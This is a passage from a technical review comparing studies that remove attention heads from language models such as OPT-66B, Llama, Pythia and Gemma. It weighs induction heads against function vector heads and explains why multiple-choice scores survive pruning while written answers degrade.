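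The function vector score comes from a method that Todd and colleagues published in 2024. The researcher first records a head's average output over normal prompts for a task. The next step is to spoil the prompts by shuffling the answers in the solved examples, so that "dogs" might go with "quack". Then the researcher puts the head's average output from the normal prompts back in and checks whether the right answer becomes more likely:

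function vector score = P(right answer | shuffled prompt, head's average output put back) − P(right answer | shuffled prompt)

A head with a high score can pass on what the task is even when the examples in the prompt are misleading.

In seven of the 12 models, the top 2% of heads by induction score and the top 2% by function vector score did not overlap. In the other five, the overlap was 5 to 15%. The two scores are still related. The top function vector heads typically ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, and the top induction heads ranked similarly high for function vector score. This relationship may come from how the heads develop in training. In Pythia's checkpoints, induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000 and function vector heads at around step 16,000, and many function vector heads had started out as induction heads. Yin and Steinhardt saw no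 function vector heads become induction heads.

### Removing one kind while protecting the other

Because the two scores are correlated, removing the top induction heads also removes some heads with high function vector scores, so a researcher can't tell which loss affected the model's performance. To separate the effects, Yin and Steinhardt removed the n highest-scoring induction heads that were not among the top 2% of function vector heads. When they removed function vector heads, they likewise kept the top 2% of induction heads.

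They removed between 1% and 20% of the heads by mean ablation, then repeated the experiment with zero ablation. Each prompt contained ten solved examples. They used 26 tasks to find the function vector heads and 19 others to measure accuracy, so that heads were not chosen and tested on the same tasks.

Without the exclusion rule, removing function vector heads hurt accuracy more than removing induction heads, which in turn hurt more than removing random heads. With the rule, removing induction heads hurt about as little as removing random heads in models above a billion parameters, while removing function vector heads still hurt substantially. The gap between function vector heads and induction heads grew with model size. In the smallest model, with 70 million parameters, the two mattered about equally. Yin and Steinhardt plot these losses as curves without quoting percentages, so they can't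 be compared directly with the 70% figure for OPT-66B.

The exclusion rule is looser at the upper end of the range. Pythia 6.9B has 1,024 heads, so protecting the top 2% exempts about 20 of them, while a 20% ablation removes about 205. Many of the removed heads will have fairly high scores on both measures, so the comparison is cleanest when only a few per cent of the heads are removed.

*How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) found the same pattern in three newly trained models on 19 tasks. Removing function vector heads reduced few-shot performance more than removing induction heads did. One of the models gained layers during training, and another reuses its layers in a loop. When larger shares of heads were removed, these two depended on induction heads more than the third, ordinary model did. The balance between the two kinds of head therefore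 seems to vary with architecture, so a result from one model may not hold for another.

Earlier enthusiasm for induction heads came partly from a different measure of in-context learning. Olsson and colleagues used the difference between a model's loss on the 50th and 500th tokens of a text, which captures how much the model benefits from more preceding text. Yin and Steinhardt found that, by this measure, induction heads were more important than function vector heads in models above 345 million parameters, although the gap shrank as models got larger.

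The measure can also improve while the model gets worse overall. Olsson and colleagues noticed that removing most of the other heads seemed to improve it. A model that has become worse at ordinary prediction has more to gain from the context, so the difference can grow.

### Removing a tenth of the heads from Llama3-70B

The most striking figures come from Yang, Cho and colleagues (2025). In *Unifying Attention Heads and Task Vectors via Hidden State Geometry*, they tested seven Llama and Gemma models on six text-classification datasets, including film-review sentiment and question type, with eight solved examples in the prompt. They ranked the heads, set the outputs of the top 10% to zero and measured accuracy. As a control, they zeroed the same number of heads chosen at random from the rest.

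The paper gives only the percentage of heads removed. Llama3-70B has 80 layers of 64 heads, or 5,120 in total, so 10% is 512 heads. The table's counts for the other models are calculated the same way.

| Model | Heads removed | Intact | Random heads removed | Previous-token heads removed | Induction heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | 14 | 66.2% | 36.5% | 16.2% | 1.2% |
| Llama2-7B | 102 | 75.1% | 48.2% | 10.6% | 0.7% |
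| Gemma-7B | 45 | 79.1% | 40.8% | 25.6% | 5.7% |
| Llama3-8B | 102 | 76.2% | 47.9% | 31.5% | 0.0% |
| Llama2-13B | 160 | 74.8% | 73.5% | 23.2% | 1.2% |
| Llama2-70B | 512 | 80.6% | 79.1% | 33.1% | 2.5% |
| Llama3-70B | 512 | 81.1% | 77.9% | 26.9% | 0.9% |

Previous-token heads attend to the token just before the current one. They also mattered when the prompt contained no solved examples, so their function is probably not specific to learning from context.

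An accuracy of 0.9% is far worse than guessing between "positive" and "negative" because Yang and colleagues counted an answer as correct only if the right label was the most likely token in the whole vocabulary. Solved examples show a model which words to answer with. Without them, on zero-shot prompts, the intact Llama models listed in the paper scored between 0.2% and 0.4%. Removing the induction heads therefore put Llama3-70B roughly where it would have been with no examples.

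Removing the induction heads did not stop the models from telling the classes apart internally. Yang and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the models' internal representations of the questions, and it separated the labels about as well as before the removal. The models had lost the link between that distinction and the right answer words. Bansal and colleagues compared only the listed options with one another, and the same damaged model might have scored well above 0.9% under that method, so the two papers' accuracy figures are not directly comparable.

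The choice of heads also needs care. Yang and colleagues classified a head as an induction head if it attended strongly from the end of the prompt to the labels of the solved examples. This test is broader than the one with repeated random tokens because it includes any head that attends to the labels, whatever the head then does with them. Averaging these heads' outputs and adding them to zero-shot prompts in Llama2-70B raised accuracy substantially, as expected of function vector heads.

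They also asked for the professions of famous people, giving four solved examples. None of the examples had the right profession as its answer, so copying a label could not work. Llama3-70B scored 61.1% intact and 26.7% without its induction heads, a large loss but much smaller than on the ordinary tasks. Removing previous-token heads did more damage here, cutting accuracy to 16.7%. The test had only 90 questions, so the figures are rough.

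### Removing ten heads from Llama-3-8B

Crosbie and Shutova removed far fewer heads. They ranked the heads of Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B by prefix matching on repeated random tokens, much as Bansal and colleagues did, and replaced the outputs of the top 1% or 3% with their averages. That is about 10 or 31 heads in Llama-3-8B and 23 or 69 in InternLM2-20B. Their random controls came from the same layers as the induction heads, so the choice of layers alone could not explain a difference between the two.

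The main tasks were artificial patterns that the models were unlikely to have memorised. In the repetition task, the model must label four-letter sequences that repeat, like "X H X H", as "Foo" and random ones as "Bar". In a word task, fruit–animal pairs get one label and furniture–profession pairs the other. The software compared only the two labels, so random guessing scores 50%. The table shows accuracy with ten solved examples.

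| Model and task | Intact | Top 1% induction | Random 1% | Top 3% induction | Random 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, repetition | 91.3% | 59.7% | 85.9% | 51.5% | 79.7% |
| Llama-3-8B, word pairs | 99.4% | 96.2% | 99.3% | 69.4% | 98.3% |
| InternLM2-20B, repetition | 88.1% | 73.4% | 86.9% | 72.5% | 84.1% |
| InternLM2-20B, word pairs | 95.6% | 90.0% | 94.6% | 89.1% | 96.3% |

Removing ten of Llama-3-8B's 1,024 heads lowered its performance on the repetition task most of the way to chance. Its performance on the word pairs hardly changed until 31 heads were removed. Removing heads affected InternLM2-20B less.

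Crosbie and Shutova measured how much better a model did on ordinary language tasks when given ten solved examples instead of none. In Llama-3-8B, removing the top 1% of induction heads cut this gain by 63.8% on a test of whether a sentence is subjective, while removing random heads cut it by 11.8%. After the same removal, the model did slightly worse at classifying the sentiment of film reviews with examples than without them. In hate-speech detection, however, removing induction heads had no more effect than removing random ones.

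In another experiment on the artificial tasks, they left the heads in place but stopped them from attending to tokens that had followed similar tokens earlier in the prompt. In Llama-3-8B, this did about as much damage as removing the heads. In InternLM2-20B it did more, and with the top 3% of heads blocked the model scored 61.2% on repetition, against 72.5% with the same heads removed. A head that attends to the wrong tokens may well do more harm than one whose output never changes. The result supports the idea that these heads work by looking back at matching tokens, though a function vector head that reads the labels would presumably be impaired by the same block.

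### Why the studies disagree about induction heads

Crosbie and Shutova call induction heads a fundamental mechanism of in-context learning. Yin and Steinhardt find that removing them barely hurts models with more than a billion parameters, provided that the top function vector heads are kept. The two studies differ in several ways.

| | Yin and Steinhardt | Crosbie and Shutova | Yang and colleagues |
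|---|---|---|---|
| Test for an induction head | repeated random tokens | repeated random tokens | attention to the labels in the prompt |
| Top function vector heads protected | yes | no | no |
| Share of heads removed | 1–20% | 1% and 3% | 10% |
| Output put in place of the head's own | average (zero as a check) | average | zero |
| Largest model | 7B | 20B | 70B |
| Typical task | many kinds, including word translation and antonyms | two or four fixed labels | two to six fixed labels |

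Yin and Steinhardt offer three explanations for the conflict with earlier work: a different measure of in-context learning, the correlation between the two kinds of head, and model size. The measure explains much of their disagreement with Olsson and colleagues, but not with Crosbie and Shutova, who also used few-shot accuracy. Model size makes the disagreement with Crosbie and Shutova harder to explain, because they tested Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B, which are both larger than any model Yin and Steinhardt tested. By Yin and Steinhardt's trend, induction heads should matter even less in those models.

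Some of the ten induction heads that Crosbie and Shutova removed from Llama-3-8B may also be function vector heads. This is plausible because removing induction heads from the models Yin and Steinhardt studied had a clear effect, which mostly vanished when they left the function vector heads in place. Apparently, a few heads that were both types at once were enough to produce the effect.

The tasks probably matter at least as much, although Yin and Steinhardt don't list them among their explanations. When the answer is always "Foo" or "Bar", the right label already appears several times in the prompt, so a head can solve the task by finding a similar example and copying its label. Copying helps little when the task is to translate a word or give its opposite, because the answer is usually a new word. The famous-people test fits this explanation, since induction heads mattered less when the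 right label was missing from the prompt.

The disagreement with Yang and colleagues is partly about terminology. Their selection rule would select many heads that Yin and Steinhardt would call function vector heads, so the collapse of Llama3-70B is compatible with either account. Repeating the "Foo" and "Bar" tasks on Llama-3-8B with its top function vector heads protected could settle most of the disagreement, but none of the three studies did this.

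### What an indispensable group implies about the other heads

This is consistent with the OPT-66B result. Ranked removal starts with the least important heads, so critical heads would be among the last removed. If 10% of the heads were critical, they would fit within the 30% that remained. Because the effect depends on the order of removal, a model that still works after losing 70% of its heads could fail after losing a different 1%.

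The order in which heads are removed matters a lot in code models. In *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models*, Katzy, Popescu and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to predict from attention patterns whether models in the StarCoder2 family would complete Java code correctly. They then zeroed the heads that the classifier relied on most. Removing a few of them improved the completions, by up to 13.6 percentage points on a test set in which half the original answers were wrong.

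Removing more heads made the model fail on everything it had got right. The 3B model, which has 720 heads, collapsed after losing 100 to 400 of them, depending on the task and on whether the heads pointed towards right or wrong answers. Removing random heads, or heads the classifier ignored, led to a gradual decline instead. Katzy and colleagues suggest that several circuits compete to produce the answer and that the collapse comes when the last one breaks, but they say this needs more research.

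However, finding an indispensable group of heads does not show that the others are dispensable. Llama3-8B scored zero without its top 10% of induction heads, but it also lost 28 points when Yang and colleagues removed a random 10% from outside the top groups. Removing heads in ranked order might still reveal many that Llama3-8B does not need, but the score of zero is not evidence of that.

The larger models look more promising, since Llama3-70B lost only about 3 points when 10% of its heads were removed at random. But removing 70% could do far more damage. Suppose every job in a model has three interchangeable heads, any one of which is enough to do it. Removing 10% of the heads at random would wipe out all three for about one job in a thousand, so the model would look almost undamaged. Removing 70% would wipe out all three for about one job in three, and the model would be useless.

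The most direct way to test whether the other heads are dispensable is to remove them all together and keep only the supposedly essential ones. Ranked removal in OPT-66B comes close to this, because with 70% of the heads removed, the model ran on the top 30% alone. The targeted studies instead removed the critical heads and kept the rest, so their results don't show whether Llama3-70B could classify film reviews with just those 512 heads.

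## Repeating ranked head removal in other model families

The 70% figure comes from one model, one way of ranking heads and one kind of score. To repeat Bansal and colleagues' experiment, researchers would rank all the heads of another large model by gradient for each task, remove them 10% at a time, and test the result on the same 14 tasks. A brief literature search found no study that did this with a model of similar size, although one may exist. The closest tests mostly use models with 1.5 to 12 billion parameters. They also differ from the OPT-66B experiment in how researchers chose the heads, how many they removed or how they measured the damage.

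### Training a switch for every head

The share closest to 70% comes from Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro (2026), in *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories*. They worked with GPT-2-XL, a 2019 model with 1,200 heads, and two Pythia models from 2023 with 1,024 heads each. They did not score the heads one by one. They gave every head an on/off switch, froze the model's weights and trained only the switches to minimise

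max(0, L with heads off − L of the intact model) + λ · Σ σ(αₕ)

Here L is the average loss on ordinary text, and αₕ is a number assigned to head h. The function σ maps αₕ to a value between 0 and 1, and the head is on if that value is above 0.5. The first term is zero as long as the trimmed model predicts text at least as well as the intact one. The second term adds a small penalty for every head left on, with λ set to 0.0001. Roughly, a head stays on only if switching it off would raise the loss by more than that penalty.

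Training the switches together has an advantage over a fixed ranking, because it can keep one of two heads that back each other up.

Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro removed 729 of GPT-2-XL's heads, or 61%, and its perplexity on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, improved from 10.08 to 9.16. They removed 39% of the heads in Pythia-2.8B and 37% in Pythia-6.9B, and perplexity again improved slightly. Removing the same number of heads at random, averaged over five draws, raised GPT-2-XL's perplexity to 146.82 and more than doubled that of both Pythia models, so the choice of heads clearly matters in these three smaller models. Bansal and colleagues ran no such control on OPT-66B.

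The researchers tuned the switches on WikiText passages and tested them on other WikiText passages, so perplexity may have improved because the tuning adapted the models slightly to Wikipedia's style. The improvement probably does not mean that the removed heads were harmful in general. When the researchers tuned the switches on LAMBADA instead, they removed different and smaller sets of heads, 47% of GPT-2-XL and 24% of each Pythia model, and accuracy on LAMBADA stayed within about half a point of the intact models. They do not report how the models trimmed for WikiText perform on LAMBADA, or the reverse. The 61% figure therefore has the same limitation as the OPT-66B curves, which describe a differently trimmed model for each task.

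These shares are not upper limits either, because Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro kept the switch setting from 1,000 training steps that gave the best result on a batch of eight sequences, not the one with the fewest heads on. A slightly worse setting might have left far fewer heads on. For the same reason, the smaller share for LAMBADA does not prove that LAMBADA needs more heads.

### The removed heads helped the models recite training text

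Perplexity on Wikipedia articles did not capture everything the removed heads did. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro also collected passages that each model could recite from its training data. They counted a passage as memorised if the model, given the passage's first k tokens and always choosing the most probable next token, reproduced the following k exactly.

At k = 32, the intact GPT-2-XL recited 5,540 passages, and the version trimmed for WikiText recited 473, a drop of 91.5%. Pythia-2.8B fell from 20,000 to 2,875 and Pythia-6.9B from 20,000 to 3,500. The models trimmed for LAMBADA kept more heads and recited more passages than those trimmed for WikiText. Pythia-2.8B, for example, recited 6,995.

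Exact recitation is a demanding test, so a fairly small change in the model can cause a large drop in the score. If a trimmed model had a 6% chance of writing a different word at each of the 32 steps, it would complete only about 14% of the passages, the same share as the trimmed Pythia-2.8B. The loss of confidence is easier to interpret. On memorised passages, the intact Pythia-2.8B gave its first choice odds of about 6,600 to 1 over its second, going by the average gap between their scores. After trimming, the odds were about 37 to 1. On other text, they fell only from about 7.5 to 1 to 6.4 to 1.

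The same could easily have happened in OPT-66B, where nobody tested recall of training text. A multiple-choice test would not detect it, because a model picks the same answer at odds of 37 to 1 as at 6,600 to 1.

Removing heads at random also suppressed recitation, but mostly because it left the models unable to predict ordinary text. The recitation counts for GPT-2-XL after random removal look wrong, because they are 140, 330 and 910 in both experiments, although one removed 729 heads and the other 558. The perplexity and accuracy controls differ between the two experiments, so the error probably affects only the recitation counts.

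After trimming, the remaining heads in GPT-2-XL and Pythia-2.8B also spread their attention over more tokens. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro suggest this happened because later heads were receiving altered input from the layers below, but they did not test this. If they are right, this is another weakness of rankings computed once on the intact model.

### Half the heads of OPT-6.7B and Llama-3-8B

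OPT-6.7B belongs to the same 2022 series as OPT-66B and has about a tenth of its parameters. Dewage, Pensky and colleagues (2026), in *Magnitude Profile Pruning*, removed 12.5%, 25% and 50% of the 1,024 heads in each of OPT-6.7B, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. They set the weights of the chosen heads to zero and, without retraining, measured perplexity on WikiText-2, a small collection of Wikipedia text.

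They compared five ways of ranking the heads. One uses gradients, much as Bansal and colleagues did, except that it multiplies each gradient by a weight and not by the head's output. Their own method looks only at the weights and needs no text at all. For each weight matrix in a layer, it measures the length rᵢ of every row and computes the mean μ and standard deviation s of those lengths. A head's score is the sum, over its rows in all its matrices, of

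max(0, rᵢ − (μ + 2s))

A head with no unusually long rows scores zero and goes first.

This method gave the best results for OPT-6.7B, with a perplexity of 18.5 after removing 12.5% of heads, 27.9 after 25% and 152 after 50%. The gradient ranking was best for Llama-3-8B, with perplexities of 11.1, 17.7 and 47.9 at the same removal levels.

Dewage and colleagues do not report the perplexity of the intact models, which makes these numbers hard to interpret. For OPT-6.7B the total increase is unknown, but perplexity rose about eightfold as the share of heads removed went from 12.5% to 50%. For Llama-3-8B the best available comparison is its successor, Llama-3.1-8B, which has the same size and layout. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (Sok, Yeom and colleagues, 2026) reports a perplexity of 7.71 for the intact Llama-3.1-8B on WikiText-2, and *Prune, Update and Trim* (Coello de Portugal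 Mecke, Hanika and Schmidt-Thieme, 2026) reports 6.41. The gap between the two figures shows how much the evaluation set-up matters. Compared with either baseline, removing half the heads made perplexity six to seven times worse.

The damage from removing half of Llama-3-8B's heads depended heavily on how the heads were ranked, so it may not contradict the finding that OPT-66B can spare 70% of its heads. With 512 heads removed, Llama-3-8B had a perplexity of 47.9 under the gradient ranking, 1,870 under a second method, 7,227 under the weight-only method and 20,009 under a fourth. Raising the threshold in the weight-only formula from 2 to 2.5 standard deviations lowered the perplexity from 7,227 to 282.8 with the same number of heads removed.

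Mistral-7B gave an even stranger result under the gradient ranking, with a perplexity of 93.6 after losing 12.5% of its heads, 13.3 after 25% and 54.1 after 50%. If the ranking was the same each time, removing another 128 heads reversed most of the perplexity increase caused by removing the first 128. Some heads in the second batch may have depended on heads in the first and produced misleading output without them. The result could also be a fault in a single run, since Dewage and colleagues used one random seed throughout.

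The experiments included no random control, so it is unclear how much better than chance even the best ranking was. They also included no gradient results for OPT-6.7B at 25% or 50%, which would have been the most useful comparison because they would have come closest to repeating the OPT-66B experiment at a smaller scale.

### What counts as one head in newer models

Each head in OPT-66B has its own query, key and value matrices and its own share of the output matrix. Llama 3, Mistral, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 instead use grouped-query attention. A layer of Llama-3-8B has 32 query heads, each with its own output, but only eight sets of keys and values, so every four query heads share one set. Sharing is meant to save memory, because a model generating text stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens to avoid recomputing them. In Llama-3-8B, it cuts this store to a quarter of the size.

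In Llama-3-8B, four query heads share each set of keys and values, so "removing a head" is ambiguous. It can mean removing the whole group of four or a single query head, in which case the keys and values have to stay because the other three query heads still use them. In OPT-66B, removing a head frees four equal blocks of weights, one each for query, key, value and output. Removing one query head from Llama-3-8B frees only two. Removing a whole group frees ten, where four OPT-style heads would free 16.

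Dewage and colleagues removed query heads individually. They gave each one a quarter of the score for the shared keys and values, which they deleted only after removing all four query heads. Coello de Portugal Mecke and colleagues removed whole groups, so Llama-3-8B had 256 removable units instead of 1,024. This is coarser because an important query head can be removed along with three useless ones. However, they directly measured how much perplexity worsened without each group, removed the few least useful groups, and then tested the remaining ones again. The OPT-66B procedure did not include this retesting. Their method also cut the feed-forward blocks and readjusted their weights, so the published results do not show the effect of removing heads alone.

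Sok and colleagues suggest that each head does more work under grouped-query attention, which would make it harder to remove. The opposite is also plausible. Four query heads that read the same keys and values can differ less from one another, so they might duplicate each other's work more often. Deciding between these explanations would require two models trained identically except for the sharing, and none of these studies includes such a pair.

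The same percentage also represents very different numbers of heads in different models. Removing 12.5% means removing 34 of the 272 heads in Gemma-3-4B, 128 of the 1,024 in Llama-3.1-8B and 144 of the 1,152 in Qwen3-4B. When Sok and colleagues removed single heads from each model, Gemma-3-4B was the most sensitive, which they attribute to its computation being spread over fewer heads.

### Multiple-choice scores hold up while written answers fail

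Two studies removed heads from newer models and tested the models on both multiple-choice questions and questions that required them to write their own answers. The studies chose which heads to remove in quite different ways.

Sok and colleagues looked for heads that seemed to be doing nothing. A head's attention weights must sum to one, even when no earlier token is relevant. In that case, many heads put nearly all their weight on the marker that begins every text, which carries no information about the content. Sok and colleagues measured each head's average attention to this marker and removed the highest-scoring heads, leaving the first and last layers unchanged.

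*High-Layer Attention Pruning with Rescaling* instead prunes all the heads in the top layers, on the theory that token representations there are too similar for attention to distinguish well. It deletes the queries and keys but keeps the values, so each position receives information only from itself. It then multiplies the layer's output by a number between 0 and 1, chosen to give the best perplexity. In three of the eight layers pruned in Llama-3.1-8B, the best number was 0, which removes the heads' output entirely.

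The method removed a quarter of the heads from Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, and a seventh from Qwen2-7B and Gemma2-9B. Average accuracy on six multiple-choice tasks fell by less than 2 points in every model. Performance on written answers fell much more. Gemma2-9B solved 68.3% of the GSM8K maths problems before the heads were removed and 30.0% afterwards, although its multiple-choice average fell only from 69.1% to 69.0%.

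The same paper also tested other rankings, and the contrast was starker with one of them, Wanda-sp. It scores a head by the size of its weights multiplied by the size of its inputs. Removing a seventh of Gemma2-9B's heads by this ranking raised the multiple-choice average slightly, to 69.5%. But the trimmed model solved none of the GSM8K problems, and its score on BBH, a set of hard reasoning tasks, fell from 70.8% to 5.6%.

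The most important qualification to the OPT-66B result is probably that all the evidence for the 70% figure comes from tasks where the model chooses between given options. Gemma2-9B still scored well on such tasks after losing most of its ability to reason in writing, and nobody tested whether the trimmed OPT-66B could still write a coherent answer.

Answer length explains part of the difference. According to the paper, an intact model typically finishes a trivia answer within 16 tokens, while a GSM8K solution often needs up to 256. If trimming added a 1% chance of a fatal error at each token, the model would get through 16 tokens without one 85% of the time, but through 256 tokens only 8% of the time. Consistent with this, Gemma2-9B under Wanda-sp still answered 60.3% of TriviaQA's short factual questions, compared with 71.5% when intact.

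Some of the damage came from how the heads were removed rather than from the loss of the information they carried. In Llama-3.1-8B, removing the heads in the top eight layers left a GSM8K score of 1.3% without rescaling and 36.2% with it. The multiple-choice average was 60.4% without rescaling and 64.0% with it. OPT-66B lost far more heads without rescaling, so its longer answers were probably badly damaged too.

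When the heads were removed from the bottom eight layers of Llama-3.1-8B instead of the top eight, again without rescaling, the multiple-choice average fell to 32.7%, below chance. This is not a random control, but it shows that performance depends on which quarter of the heads is removed.

Sok and colleagues got similar results by removing heads from newer models. Removing 12.5% of the heads from Qwen3-4B, a 2025 model, barely changed its average on eight multiple-choice tasks (64.9% before, 64.3% after) but lowered its GSM8K score from 86.1% to 31.7%. Gemma-3-12B's GSM8K score fell much less, from 71.5% to 66.7%.

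Seven of those eight tasks were among the 14 used for OPT-66B, which allows a fairly direct comparison. When Sok and colleagues removed a quarter of Llama-3.1-8B's heads, average accuracy on the seven shared tasks fell by 2.9 points. Accuracy on the eighth task, MMLU, a broad exam covering academic and professional subjects, fell by 12.9 points, even though they had used MMLU questions to choose the heads. OPT-66B's average hardly changed when the same share of its heads was removed. The smaller model therefore seems to tolerate head removal less well on the same tasks, though the difference is modest and the head rankings were not the same.

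Perplexity worsened more than accuracy, rising from 7.71 to 20.55 in Llama-3.1-8B after a quarter of its heads were removed. Zero ablation may explain part of this increase, since a head that always attends to the same opening token adds nearly the same output every time. Mean ablation would roughly preserve that output and might have raised perplexity much less, but Sok and colleagues did not try it.

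They also found that the choice of heads is not unique. When each method removed 12.5% of the heads from Llama-3.1-8B, theirs and Wanda-sp agreed on only a little over half of them. The multiple-choice averages were 66.9% and 64.7%, respectively, against 67.3% for the intact model. The model could apparently lose either set with little harm to these scores, but this doesn't show that it could lose both.

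### A translation study that removed only a tenth

Sia, Mueller and Duh reached the opposite conclusion from Bansal and colleagues. In *Where does In-context Learning Happen in Large Language Models?* (NeurIPS 2024), they found that they could switch off only around 10% of heads, and concluded that the heads themselves are not redundant.

Most of the paper by Sia and colleagues is about attention to the prompt rather than head removal. They gave models instructions and solved examples for translation or programming, then blocked all attention to that part of the prompt from a given layer upwards. Llama-3.1-8B translated from English to French almost as well as usual when they blocked it from layer 14 of 32. The earlier layers had apparently already identified the task, so the later ones no longer needed to attend to the instructions and examples. With five examples in the prompt, skipping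 them in the remaining layers would save about 45% of the computation. The redundancy they describe is therefore in the upper layers' attention to the examples, not in whole heads.

They tested head removal in only two models, GPT-Neo 2.7B (2021) and BLOOM-3B (2022), and only on translation. They trained a switch for each head and penalized heads left on, as Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro did later. They trained the switches on 10,000 English–French sentence pairs from the European Parliament and used BLEU to score translations of a separate set of texts. The switches turned off about 64 of GPT-Neo's 640 heads and 96 of BLOOM's 960.

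However, the translations did not get noticeably worse. With five examples in the prompt, the BLEU score was 24.3 before and 24.1 after, and with no examples it rose from 18.3 to 20.1. (The table does not name the model.) The switches also worked for translation into Portuguese, which they had not been trained on, scoring 25.8 against 25.9. Because quality was still flat, the test did not find the point at which the model breaks. Sia and colleagues tried four sizes of penalty and kept the one that gave the best translations, and a larger penalty would normally switch off more heads. Their 10% is best read as a share of heads that these models can lose without harming translation, and it gives little indication of how many more they could lose.

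They acknowledge that the question of how many heads a model can lose is slightly ill-posed, since the answer depends on the method. They attribute the low figure to training on general text, which they say spreads a model's abilities more widely than training only to translate. Earlier researchers had removed up to 90% of heads from a translation model. This may be true of GPT-Neo and BLOOM, but it can't be the full explanation, because OPT-66B was also trained on general text.

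### How far metric, ranking and size explain the disagreement

The table shows the closest tests side by side. The multiple-choice results are averages over six tasks in *High-Layer Attention Pruning with Rescaling* and eight in the paper by Sok and colleagues.

| Study | Model | Parameters | Heads removed | Metric | Intact → trimmed | Same number removed at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
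| Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro | GPT-2-XL | 1.5B | 61% | WikiText perplexity | 10.08 → 9.16 | 146.82 |
| Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro | Pythia-2.8B | 2.8B | 39% | WikiText perplexity | 7.56 → 7.32 | 18.30 |
| Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro | Pythia-6.9B | 6.9B | 37% | WikiText perplexity | 6.90 → 6.73 | 17.20 |
| Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro | GPT-2-XL | 1.5B | 47% | LAMBADA accuracy | 61.3% → 61.5% | 20.1% |
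| Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro | Pythia-2.8B | 2.8B | 24% | LAMBADA accuracy | 74.9% → 75.4% | 36.2% |
| Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro | Pythia-6.9B | 6.9B | 24% | LAMBADA accuracy | 78.1% → 77.6% | 41.0% |
| Dewage and colleagues | OPT-6.7B | 6.7B | 50% | WikiText perplexity | not reported → 152 | none |
| Dewage and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | 8B | 50% | WikiText perplexity | not reported → 47.9 | none |
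| Dewage and colleagues | Mistral-7B | 7B | 50% | WikiText perplexity | not reported → 54.1 | none |
| *High-Layer Attention Pruning with Rescaling* | Llama-3.1-8B | 8B | 25% | multiple choice; GSM8K | 65.6% → 64.0%; 49.7% → 36.2% | none |
| *High-Layer Attention Pruning with Rescaling* | Mistral-7B | 7B | 25% | multiple choice; GSM8K | 65.7% → 64.6%; 36.5% → 23.9% | none |
| *High-Layer Attention Pruning with Rescaling* | Qwen2-7B | 7B | 14% | multiple choice; GSM8K | 67.6% → 66.8%; 78.3% → 62.2% | none |
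| *High-Layer Attention Pruning with Rescaling* | Gemma2-9B | 9B | 14% | multiple choice; GSM8K | 69.1% → 69.0%; 68.3% → 30.0% | none |
| Sok and colleagues | Gemma-3-4B | 4B | 12.5% | multiple choice; GSM8K | 64.8% → 64.1%; 39.2% → 26.3% | none |
| Sok and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | 8B | 12.5% | multiple choice; GSM8K | 67.3% → 66.9%; 49.1% → 44.5% | none |
| Sok and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | 4B | 12.5% | multiple choice; GSM8K | 64.9% → 64.3%; 86.1% → 31.7% | none |
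| Sia and colleagues | GPT-Neo and BLOOM | 2.7B and 3B | about 10% | translation, BLEU | 24.3 → 24.1 (one of the two) | none |

Different metrics can lead to different verdicts on the same trimmed model, so the choice of metric must account for much of the disagreement between studies. No metric is consistently stricter than the others. With a quarter of Llama-3.1-8B's heads removed, Wanda-sp gave a much better perplexity than the method of Sok and colleagues (10.75 against 20.55) but a lower multiple-choice average (57.2% against 63.1%).

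The ranking probably matters at least as much. Pythia-6.9B (2023) and OPT-6.7B (2022) are similar in size. When Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro removed 37% of the heads from Pythia-6.9B, its perplexity improved slightly. When Dewage and colleagues removed 25% from OPT-6.7B, its perplexity was 50% higher than with 12.5% removed. The models differ in other ways, but the obvious difference between the experiments is that Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro learned which heads to remove by training on text similar to the test text, while Dewage and colleagues chose them from the model's weights.

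The two studies that trained switches removed different shares of heads mostly because they stopped at different points. One removed 24% or 39% of the heads in Pythia-2.8B, and the other removed about 10% of those in GPT-Neo 2.7B, with no observed decline in either model's performance. These shares reflect the penalties and stopping rules the researchers chose, and don't show how many heads the models needed.

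There is less evidence on the effect of model size. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro removed a smaller share from the larger models, the opposite of what would explain why OPT-66B could lose so much. But GPT-2-XL has a different design from the Pythia models, and the two Pythia models lost nearly equal shares. Coello de Portugal Mecke and colleagues removed half of all the parameters from six Qwen3 models and measured perplexity on WikiText-2, and their results suggest that larger models tolerate removal better.

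| Model | Intact | Half the parameters removed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 20.97 | 108.2 | 5.2 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 16.75 | 65.62 | 3.9 |
| Qwen3-4B | 13.75 | 40.97 | 3.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 9.73 | 28.44 | 2.9 |
| Qwen3-14B | 8.64 | 18.19 | 2.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.59 | 15.16 | 2.0 |

When Coello de Portugal Mecke and colleagues removed weights from Qwen3 models, the larger models suffered less relative damage. This fits the random removals by Yang and colleagues, which hurt Llama3-70B far less than Llama3-8B. But most of the weights removed from the Qwen3 models were in the feed-forward blocks, so the trend may be weak evidence about heads.

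If size does matter, the losses in 7- and 8-billion-parameter models would not contradict the OPT-66B result, and a 70-billion-parameter model might well tolerate the removal of far more heads than Llama-3.1-8B. The cleanest check would be to apply the OPT-66B procedure unchanged to OPT-6.7B. The two models come from the same series, so size would be the main difference, and because OPT-6.7B has a tenth of the parameters, the experiment would need far less compute than the original.

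## Switching heads off separately for each input

In the removal studies so far, researchers chose one set of heads for a task or a whole model and removed it for every input. Per-input masking chooses the set separately for each input, so a head that is off for one question can be on for the next. The resulting percentages measure the share of heads switched off for a given input, not the share that the model never needs.

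### Why masking 80% is not deleting 80%

Take an invented model with ten heads and three inputs, each of which needs two heads.

| Input | Heads it needs | Heads that can be off |
|---|---|---|
| first | 1 and 2 | 3 to 10 (80%) |
| second | 3 and 4 | 1, 2 and 5 to 10 (80%) |
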